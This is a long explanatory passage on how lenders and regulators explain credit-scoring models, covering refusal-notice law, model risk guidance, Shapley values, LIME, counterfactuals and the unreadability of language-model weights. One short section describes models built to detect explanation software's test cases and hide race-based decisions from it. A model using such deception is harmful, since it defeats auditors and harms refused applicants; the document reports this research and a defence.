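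The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of duties when the lender has used a credit report. The lender must disclose any credit score it relied on and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. According to US Federal Reserve guidance, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused because of her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

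The key factors explain the agency's score, but the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason. Suppose a bank's own model uses the agency's score as one input, alongside income and existing debts. High card balances may have lowered the applicant's score, while the bank refused her mainly because of her income. Under the commentary, a lender that only passes on the key factors hasn't given the reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

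### Withdrawn guidance and a changed regulation

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to machine learning. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use black-box models, according to DSNews, a mortgage-industry publication. In Circular 2023-03, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the bureau said that a lender may not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason doesn't accurately identify the cause of the refusal.

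The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The CFPB wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

Lenders must still be able to explain their models' refusals after the withdrawal of the circulars, because the circulars interpreted a duty that already existed in the Act and in Regulation B. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, and a lender that can't work out why its model refused somebody can't give them, whatever the model's design. The withdrawal does remove the bureau's plain statement that complexity is no excuse, and it probably makes enforcement less likely. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues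 AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau restated the duty in a new Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. The duty applies whether or not that unconfirmed report is correct.

The bureau amended Regulation B in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026, but left the regulation's rules on notices unchanged. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises three main changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes it.

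Opponents are challenging the rule in two federal courts. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They are contesting the same three changes, so a victory for them wouldn't affect what a refusal notice has to contain.

The end of the effects test does change what a regulator can do with an explanation. Suppose a coefficient shows that a lender's model gives renters lower scores, and that this excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group. Under the old test, that could be enough for a case if the lender had no legitimate business justification. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new commentary, under which a neutral criterion is a problem only if it serves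 as a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a group. The coefficient shows how renting affects the score, but the regulator has to establish the lender's intention from other evidence.

Colorado instead gives customers access to the data. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection. This disclosure helps a borrower whose file contains someone else's late payments, but it doesn't show which entries in an accurate file affected the decision.

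### What customers can ask for in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions in every industry. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision, but the person can then still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

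Many lenders buy their scores from an agency. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. The ruling, in case C-634/21 about the German credit agency SCHUFA, rejected the argument that the lender, not the agency, makes the decision.

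In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court explained on 27 February 2025 what the "logic involved" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation. According to the Court, such a customer can require the firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. The firm can't satisfy this by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

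A lender could therefore send a refused applicant all its coefficients, which describe its calculation perfectly, and still breach the GDPR. The Court suggested that the firm might instead tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the applicant with 532 points would have scored 578 and passed if she had made no late payments and used 60% of her card limit. The lender would use its coefficients to work this out, but wouldn't have to show them to her. It could do the same with a model that has no coefficients by running it again with the changed data.

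Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a firm making this argument must give the allegedly protected information, such as a formula, to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) note in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that the finance-specific uses on that list are credit and insurance underwriting. For insurance, the list includes only life and health cover. Article 86 doesn't require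 the decision to be fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer confirm what the system recommends. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the person the same right.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

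The AI Act also uses the word "parameters". A supplier's technical documentation for a high-risk system, which authorities can request, has to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". The Act doesn't define the term, but its definitions of training and validation data mention both "learnable" and "non-learnable" parameters, which correspond to learned numbers and hyperparameters. A supplier could read the documentation rule as referring to either kind, or to input variables. The legislator seems unlikely to have wanted an entry for each of several billion weights.

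### Models that determine a bank's capital

Supervisors need to know whether a bank can rely on a model across all its loans, and they can learn little about that from the reason for one refusal. Their rules are strictest where the model determines how much capital the bank must hold against losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, lets banks use their own models to estimate borrowers' chances of default if the supervisor approves. Lower estimates generally reduce the capital required, so a bank can benefit from an overly optimistic model.

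While preparing these rules in 2001, the committee warned that a "black box" gives no confidence in the ratings if bank staff don't understand it well, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. They list the main requirements that followed: the method must be conceptually sound and predict well, the bank must document the model's design and assumptions, and its board and senior managers are responsible for understanding the limitations of the results.

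The Basel standard also requires a detailed outline of the theory, the assumptions, and the mathematical and empirical basis of the estimates. The EU made this law in its Capital Requirements Regulation. A bank could hardly document the mathematical basis of a logistic regression without giving the coefficients. With a neural network, it could describe the architecture, the data and the fitting procedure, and attach a file with all the weights. The documentation would then be complete, but the supervisor would learn little from the file. Under the Basel standard, a bank that buys its model can't excuse gaps in the documentation by saying that the vendor's technology is proprietary.

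The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB expects such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Explainability is therefore a matter of degree, and a model without readable coefficients could be acceptable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

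### The new US guidance on model risk

For most other models at US banks, the main reference from 2011 to 2026 was SR 11-7, a guidance letter on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies asked banks to document each model in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it operates. They also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a bank makes small changes to the inputs and parameter values and checks that the output moves within an expected range. An analyst can do this in an afternoon for a regression with a handful of coefficients.

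The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the letter on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its own handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

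Banks should now match the effort they put into checking a model to the risk it carries. A model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number of assumptions behind it. Its materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and monitor its performance. A material model needs "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

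Validation has three components. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers or markets change. Neither requires anyone to understand the model's internal workings. The third component is the assessment of conceptual soundness, in which the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, as well as the tests run during its development. The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

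For a scorecard, examining the theoretical construction can mean checking whether each input's coefficient makes sense. For a machine-learning model that combines thousands of small rules, a bank can instead estimate how strongly each input affects the results. Or it can benchmark the model, for example by scoring last year's applicants with both the new model and the old scorecard. If the two disagree about 600 of 10,000 applicants, the validators know which files to read, but they don't yet know which model is wrong or why. The agencies offer these methods as alternatives and don't define "interpretability measures", so a bank could follow the guidance on this point without explaining the model's internal workings.

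The documentation requirements are also looser. The new text describes adequate documentation as helpful, for instance for continuity and for tracking recommendations, but sets no standard of detail. It drops SR 11-7's recommendation to vary the parameter values. The agencies accept that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology for a model it buys from a vendor, but the bank should still develop an understanding of the model's design and test its performance. This position is softer than the Basel standard's position on capital models.

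SR 26-2 isn't binding, and the agencies state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC and the FDIC have since adopted a rule that focuses the definition of such practices on material financial risks, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). A bank with a model that predicts well but that it can't explain therefore faces little supervisory risk under the guidance alone. Under Regulation B, however, a bank breaks the law if it can't give a refused applicant accurate reasons.

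Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC bulletin also announces a request for information on how banks use AI. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, but it doesn't define "generative", so it is unclear how a bank should classify a language model that it has adapted to read loan applications and return a single probability of default. Either way, the refusal notice would need specific reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes no exception for any type of model.

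### Who can ask for the coefficients themselves

US insurance regulators come closest to requiring a parameter-by-parameter explanation. State laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers often have to file their rates with supporting material. Reviewers who follow the NAIC white paper, which is only advice to state regulators, can ask for an insurer's coefficients and check them one by one. They are judging a tariff that applies to every customer, so reasons for individual premiums wouldn't serve this purpose.

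| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What the firm has to provide | Does this include parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refused applicant | Principal reasons for the decision | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Refused applicant | Credit score and its key factors | No |
| Colorado's AI law, from 2027 | Refused customer | Data that the AI used | No |
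| GDPR, Article 15 | Person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | No, and a complex formula alone isn't enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No |
| SR 26-2 (not binding) | The bank's validators and managers | Evidence that the model is sound and works | Not necessarily |
| Basel and EU rules on capital models | Bank supervisor | Theory, assumptions and mathematical basis | In practice yes, for a regression |
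| US insurance rate review | State regulator | Support for the filed rates | Yes, if the reviewer asks |

Customers are entitled to reasons or data, and only supervisors can realistically claim a right to see the parameters. Even supervisors receive coefficients mostly because the models they review happen to have them. None of these rules requires a firm to use a model in which each parameter has its own meaning.

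Regulation B does contain one rule about the value of a parameter. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system only if the system doesn't assign a negative value to the age of applicants who are 62 or older. In effect, these applicants must get at least as many points for their age as the younger group that the lender favours most. An examiner can check this on a scorecard by reading the rows for age. If the model has no such rows, the examiner has to change the age on many applications, score them again and compare the results.

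## How are models without coefficients explained?

When lenders began to use boosted trees and small neural networks, they no longer had coefficients to read. They measured how each input affects the result from outside the model, and stopped explaining what each parameter does.

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether card utilisation is above 62%, and gives the same number to everyone who ends up in the same group. A boosted model adds up the numbers from hundreds of small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The thresholds are parameters, and each one is easy to read on its own. But a large model may split on utilisation in hundreds of places, and most of these splits apply only to applicants who met certain conditions earlier in the same tree, so a reader can't tell from a list of thresholds how utilisation affects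 the model's output.

Neural networks have the same problem. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the American research organisation FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested credit models, including one with 652 inputs and two hidden layers. With 30 neurons in each layer, that makes about 20,500 weights. The first layer multiplies each input by 30 of these weights, and the second layer combines the results.

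### Shapley values

The best-known way to measure the effect of inputs comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players, and they divide the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output. Write v(S) for the model's average output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others are unknown. The Shapley value of input i is

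φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. If the inputs join one at a time in random order, the fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the inputs in S have joined before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output when i joins.

Suppose a boosted model has two inputs, and it gives the following estimates for an applicant with high utilisation and several late payments.

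| Inputs that have the applicant's values | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Utilisation only | 6% |
| Late payments only | 8% |
| Both | 20% |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of ½:

φ(utilisation) = ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (20 − 8) = 7 points

φ(late payments) = ½ × (8 − 4) + ½ × (20 − 6) = 9 points

Together they make up the full 16 points between 4% and 20%. If the two effects added up, the model would estimate 10%. The other 10 points come from the combination, and the Shapley formula gives half of them to each input. In the earlier insurance example, marriage took 46 or 559 dollars off the expected claim, depending on the order. Its Shapley value is the average, about 303 dollars.

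Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the explanation method SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the output. An input missing from the case must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall.

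For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula gives a familiar result. When input i joins, the model replaces its average value with the applicant's value, and the output changes by

φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

whichever inputs joined earlier. Every order gives the same answer, so the averaging makes no difference. The refused applicant from the scorecard example had 80% utilisation against an average of 40%, and the coefficient was −0.02. Her Shapley value for utilisation is −0.8 in log-odds, or the same 23.1 lost points that the lender got from its coefficients. The older practice is therefore a special case of the newer one.

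### Unknown inputs and overlapping inputs

The three conditions determine how to divide the output, but v(S) depends on how unknown inputs are handled. Software often fills them in with values from other applicants, as if the inputs were independent. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 21-year-old with a 25-year-old account. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead averages over applicants who resemble this one on the known inputs, which is harder to calculate.

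The choice matters for the lender that entered utilisation twice, once overall and once for the main card. If the two figures are equal for every applicant, the three models with different coefficients give identical scores, but their explanations may differ.

| Model | Coefficients (overall, main card) | Points lost if the software assumes independence | Points lost if it uses similar applicants |
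|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02, 0 | 23.1 and 0 | 11.5 and 11.5 |
| B | −0.01, −0.01 | 11.5 and 11.5 | 11.5 and 11.5 |
| C | −0.05, +0.03 | 57.7 and −34.6 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

Assuming that inputs are independent gives an explanation that follows each model's formula, but the explanation can differ between models whose results match for every real applicant. Using similar applicants gives the same explanation for such models, but it attributes part of model A's result to main-card utilisation, an input that model A ignores. That attribution is a legal problem in a refusal notice, because Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be factors the lender actually scored.

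*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one model relies more on the first of two overlapping inputs, and an equally good model relies more on the second, one ranking can't match both models unless it leaves the inputs tied. Grouping the inputs avoids this conflict, as it did for the scorecard, but better software won't remove it. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking software Lean has verified it.

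Shapley values are also hard to calculate. With 652 inputs, the number of possible sets of inputs has 197 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. General-purpose software estimates them from a sample of sets. TreeSHAP, the version for trees, uses the branches to calculate exact values quickly, once someone has decided how to treat unknown inputs.

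### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a model's output for one case, such as a loan application, by fitting a small linear regression. The software makes altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits the regression to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The lender gets coefficients, but they apply only to applications similar to that one.

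The analyst has to choose the size of that neighbourhood. If the model's estimated risk is flat up to 75% utilisation and then climbs steeply, a narrow neighbourhood will give an applicant at 80% a much larger coefficient for utilisation than a wide one will. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, but Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes its regression return Shapley values. Those weights are largest for copies that keep nearly all or almost none of the applicant's values.

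A counterfactual explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, states a small change that would have reversed the decision. Counterfactuals contain information that Shapley values leave out. Suppose the lender in the two-input example refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. The applicant could get the loan by fixing either problem, since her estimated risk would fall to 6% or 8%. A second model might estimate 4% with neither problem, 11% with high utilisation, 13% with late payments and 20% with both. The Shapley values would again be 7 and 9 points, but fixing one problem would no longer be enough.

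Most refused applicants have many possible counterfactuals, so the lender has to choose among them. It also has to rule out advice that nobody can follow, such as reducing the number of past defaults.

### Models that keep readable parts

A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

ln(odds of repayment) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can look up utilisation's contribution on a graph, whatever the other inputs are. The binned scorecard was already a model of this kind, with step functions instead of curves.

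An explainable boosting machine gets its curves from boosted trees, each built from a single input. The software goes through the inputs many times, then adds up all the trees for each input. The result may contain thousands of split points and still be readable, because all the splits on one input, such as utilisation, end up in one graph. An ordinary boosted model is therefore unreadable more because its trees mix inputs than because it has many parameters.

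An additive model doesn't mix inputs, so it can't represent effects that depend on a combination of them. In the two-input example, an additive model that matched the first three estimates would give about 12% for an applicant with both problems, not 20%. Modellers can add a term for a chosen pair of inputs and show it as a coloured grid. Caruana and colleagues used such pairs in their pneumonia work. Overlapping inputs remain a problem because a change in one curve can offset a change in another, as with coefficients.

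Lenders can also keep an ordinary boosted model and restrict the direction of its effects. With a monotonic constraint on late payments, for example, one more late payment can never lower the estimated risk. A reviewer then knows the direction of the effect for every applicant, but not its size.

One company in Blattner and Spiess's study supplied a boosted model with 192 inputs and put such constraints on 187 of them. The weakest company model ranked a defaulting borrower as riskier than a repaying one 84.4% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the researchers' own boosted model, which had no constraints. Blattner and Spiess don't say which result belongs to which company, but the constrained model was at most 2.7 points worse than theirs. However, the company set the constraints automatically from an analysis of SHAP values, partly because the credit bureau had hidden many of the inputs'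 names. Constraints chosen this way could enforce a pattern like the one for asthma, whereas a doctor or a loan officer would have set the direction from knowledge of the subject.

### The equations inside a ReLU network

Some neural networks, such as ReLU networks, contain exact regression equations. The neurons in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* how to convert such a network into an equivalent set of local linear models. The method depends on the activation pattern, which is the list of which neurons are on or off for a given case.

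Consider a network with two neurons, where x₁ is utilisation and x₂ is the number of late payments:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 30)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 20x₂ − 100)

ln(odds of default) = −4 + 0.02h₁ + 0.03h₂

For an applicant with 80% utilisation and two late payments, both neurons are on. We can then drop the "max" and collect the terms:

ln(odds of default) = −7.6 + 0.05x₁ + 0.6x₂

For an applicant with 50% utilisation and one late payment, the second neuron is off, and the equation becomes −4.6 + 0.02x₁, in which late payments have no effect. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these are exact, and they apply to every applicant with the same activation pattern.

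They stop being valid where a neuron switches. By the first equation, removing both late payments should lower the log-odds by 1.2, but it lowers them by only 0.6. Removing the first late payment brings the second neuron to zero, so removing the other payment changes nothing.

The number of equations can also become unmanageable. Sixty neurons allow 2⁶⁰ on-off patterns, roughly a billion billion, although real applicants would produce only a small fraction of them. Modellers can reduce the number by forcing many weights to zero. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), this left a little over ten equations in an artificial two-input example. The paper still gives such networks four stars for explaining single cases but only two and a half for explaining the whole model.

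### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

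The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several datasets. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 inputs, than on a seven-input dataset about criminal defendants. They disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. In 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements in a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

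Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Four of the six use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Two of these report the gradient itself, in one case averaged over slightly altered copies of the input. The other two multiply gradients by the input's value or by its distance from a baseline. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the coefficient, so for the refused applicant the gradient ranks late payments first (0.6), account age second (0.05) and utilisation last (0.02). Her Shapley values put utilisation second and account age last, because they also count how far she is from the average. Both rankings are correct, but a refusal notice needs the comparison with other applicants. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the two methods that report the gradient itself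 consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the two that multiply it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. A bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Models built to fool the methods

A dishonest lender could also build a model to mislead the explanation software. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such attacks, which exploit the artificial cases both methods rely on. A model that detects these cases can apply a harmless rule to them while deciding about real people by race. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. If a bank's validators have access to the model, they can also run a simpler check by changing the suspect input on real applications and seeing whether the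 output changes. However, if the change produces an unusual combination of inputs, the model may still detect the test.

### A proof about local questions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about methods that, like SHAP, divide the difference between the output and a baseline into a share for each input, and that treat each input separately when the model does. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether slightly increasing one input would raise or lower her estimated risk. For a reasonably flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, the theorem shows that no rule for answering her from these shares is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

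The proof works because the shares depend on how the model behaves on baseline cases, most of which are far from the applicant. One can change the model far from her to give an input any share, without changing its behaviour near her. Two models can therefore give utilisation the same share even though higher utilisation raises her predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other.

The theorem describes a worst case, and the methods might do better on a lender's model. The researchers therefore trained neural networks on real data, ten for each dataset, and changed inputs by as much as a tenth of their range in either direction. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables of data. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the sign of the coefficient gives the direction.

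Shapley values support reason codes better than they support advice. A lender that lists late payments as a reason is comparing the applicant with others, and a Shapley value measures that comparison. If the lender takes the same number to mean that fewer late payments would help, it is predicting how the model would respond to a small change in the application. It should test that prediction by running the model repeatedly with the change, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

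*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs.

### Tests on consumer credit

Lenders need to explain why they refuse applicants, and Blattner and Spiess tested tools for doing this. They took 3,000 credit-card applicants whose default risk a boosted model estimated at above 10%, and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools were then used to identify the four inputs that had contributed most to each refusal.

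For each applicant, the researchers looked for another person with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four inputs accounted for the refusal, the model should refuse the other person too. The table shows the share of these matches that the model accepted, so lower is better.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 9% | 4% |
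| LIME | 18% | 28% |
| At random | 27% | 33% |

LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, but the comparison isn't quite fair to it because two of its three versions ranked inputs by absolute size, so their lists could include inputs that had helped the applicant. Two SHAP tools also ranked inputs this way, and the complex models accepted about a fifth of their lookalikes. This small ranking decision thus explains much of the poor result, though even the best LIME version had an acceptance rate of 20%.

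Even good tools gave different lists of four inputs. For the complex models, the lists from two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values had an average of 1.8 inputs in common, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Grouping inputs by what they describe, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, raised these averages to about 2.3 and 2.7. Changing the model made more difference than changing the tool, since the same type of tool gave lists for the boosted model and the logistic regression that shared only one input in four.

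The explanations were much less useful as advice. Improving the four inputs with the largest positive SHAP values got only 13% of applicants accepted by the complex models. When the researchers asked for a realistic path to approval within a year, the proposals for the logistic regression averaged 8 changes and worked for 80% of applicants, compared with 62 changes and 36% for the boosted model. One tool's proposals worked for 98% of applicants but averaged 235 changes per person.

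The study has no list of true reasons to check the tools against, so it can only show that some tools do better than others or than chance. It also doesn't cover how a lender turns an input into a reason that a customer can read.

### Should lenders use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that trying to explain black-box models is a mistake. If an explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs, such as credit records.

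Her first point applies most strongly to LIME, because LIME replaces the model with a simpler one. A Shapley value can be calculated exactly, but it is still a summary, and the two models with shares of 7 and 9 points show how much a summary can leave out.

The usual reply is that complex models predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, if banks add safeguards. In Blattner and Spiess's figures, the boosted model did predict better, with 87.1% correct rankings against 82.0% for the logistic regression, but it also had 652 inputs to the regression's 44, so the difference doesn't isolate the value of complexity. One company's model used only 20 inputs and a secret method designed to be easier to interpret. Since no company model scored below 84.4%, this one closed at least 2.4 points of the 5.1-point gap.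 None of the models was tuned as a real lending model would be, so the remaining gap could be smaller or larger in practice.

Even a two-point gap can matter a lot to a large lender and to borrowers whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse. Rudin's argument is strongest where a lender hasn't seriously tried a readable model. The lender can fit an explainable boosting machine to the same inputs and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose, which is a better basis for the decision than a general belief about accuracy.

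Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, allows both approaches. An insurer might use a complex model only to challenge a traditional one, or might have to use it with tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it could consider a simpler model instead.

Lenders also have models already in use, some from outside suppliers. Replacing one takes time, and applicants refused under the old model still have a right to accurate reasons. Lenders can't get those reasons from the new model, so they have to explain the old one.

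## Why can the weights of a language model not be read like coefficients?

A bank that runs a language model on its own computers can look up any weight in the model file. Suppose an analyst finds the number 0.37 in a matrix in the twelfth layer. If the number were in a scorecard, it would be in a named row, and she could state how it affects every applicant's score. She can't do this for a weight in the language model. Most of the difficulty would remain even if the network were small enough to print on a page, though people usually blame the enormous number of weights.

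### Effects that come and go

In the simplest regression, y = βx, raising β by 0.1 always moves y by 0.1x. A feed-forward neuron with a single input computes

y = v × max(0, wx)

where w is the weight on the way in and v is the weight on the way out. The table shows what happens when w rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| x | v | y when w = 0.5 | y when w = 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | +1.2 |
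| 4 | −3 | −6 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| −4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

y changes by 0.1 × v × x while the neuron is on and doesn't change while it is off. The sign of w doesn't determine the direction of the effect either, because the direction also depends on v. An insurance reviewer can ask why a positive coefficient should raise the predicted cost, but can't sensibly ask the same question about w alone.

In a language model, x comes from the layers below, which have conditions of their own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way weights can have no effect on a particular text, which is by multiplying a combination of activations that comes to zero. Many newer models add further conditions. Neurons in Meta's Llama 3 multiply two weighted sums together, so the effect of a weight in one sum depends on the size of the other. Attention layers also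 compare tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one with numbers computed from another.

The effect of one part of a language model can depend on whether other parts do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". The model's first choice to continue "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial". Across 8,000 texts ending in "an", setting all six neurons to zero changed the probability of the model's original first choice by an average of 42 percentage points. Removing any single one had almost no effect, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

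Even a small network can have conditional effects, as the one-neuron example shows, and such effects can still be explained. A regression with a term for distance times past claims has them too, and the two-neuron credit network in the previous section reduced to a few equations that anybody could read. Those equations were readable because their conditions concerned utilisation and late payments, whereas most conditions in a language model concern activations that nobody has named.

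### The same answers from different weights

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. Its value matrix uses each token's vector to compute the numbers to pass on to other positions. Its output matrix converts the mixture of those numbers into a vector that is added to the current token's vector.

Take a head that passes on a single number, n, computed from two entries a and b of an earlier token's vector:

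n = 0.4a + 0.1b

The head then adds 0.6n to the first entry of the current token's vector and −0.2n to the second. If a = 2 and b = 1, n is 0.9 and the additions are 0.54 and −0.18. If we double the two weights in the value matrix, to 0.8 and 0.2, and halve the two in the output matrix, to 0.3 and −0.1, n becomes 1.8 but the additions stay the same. This also holds when the head mixes several tokens, because doubling the numbers doubles their weighted average, and the proportions of the mixture come from other matrices. The model will therefore give the same probabilities for every text.

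The factor could also be a thousand or −1, and a factor of −1 would flip the signs of all four weights. So neither the size nor the sign of such a weight has a fixed meaning.

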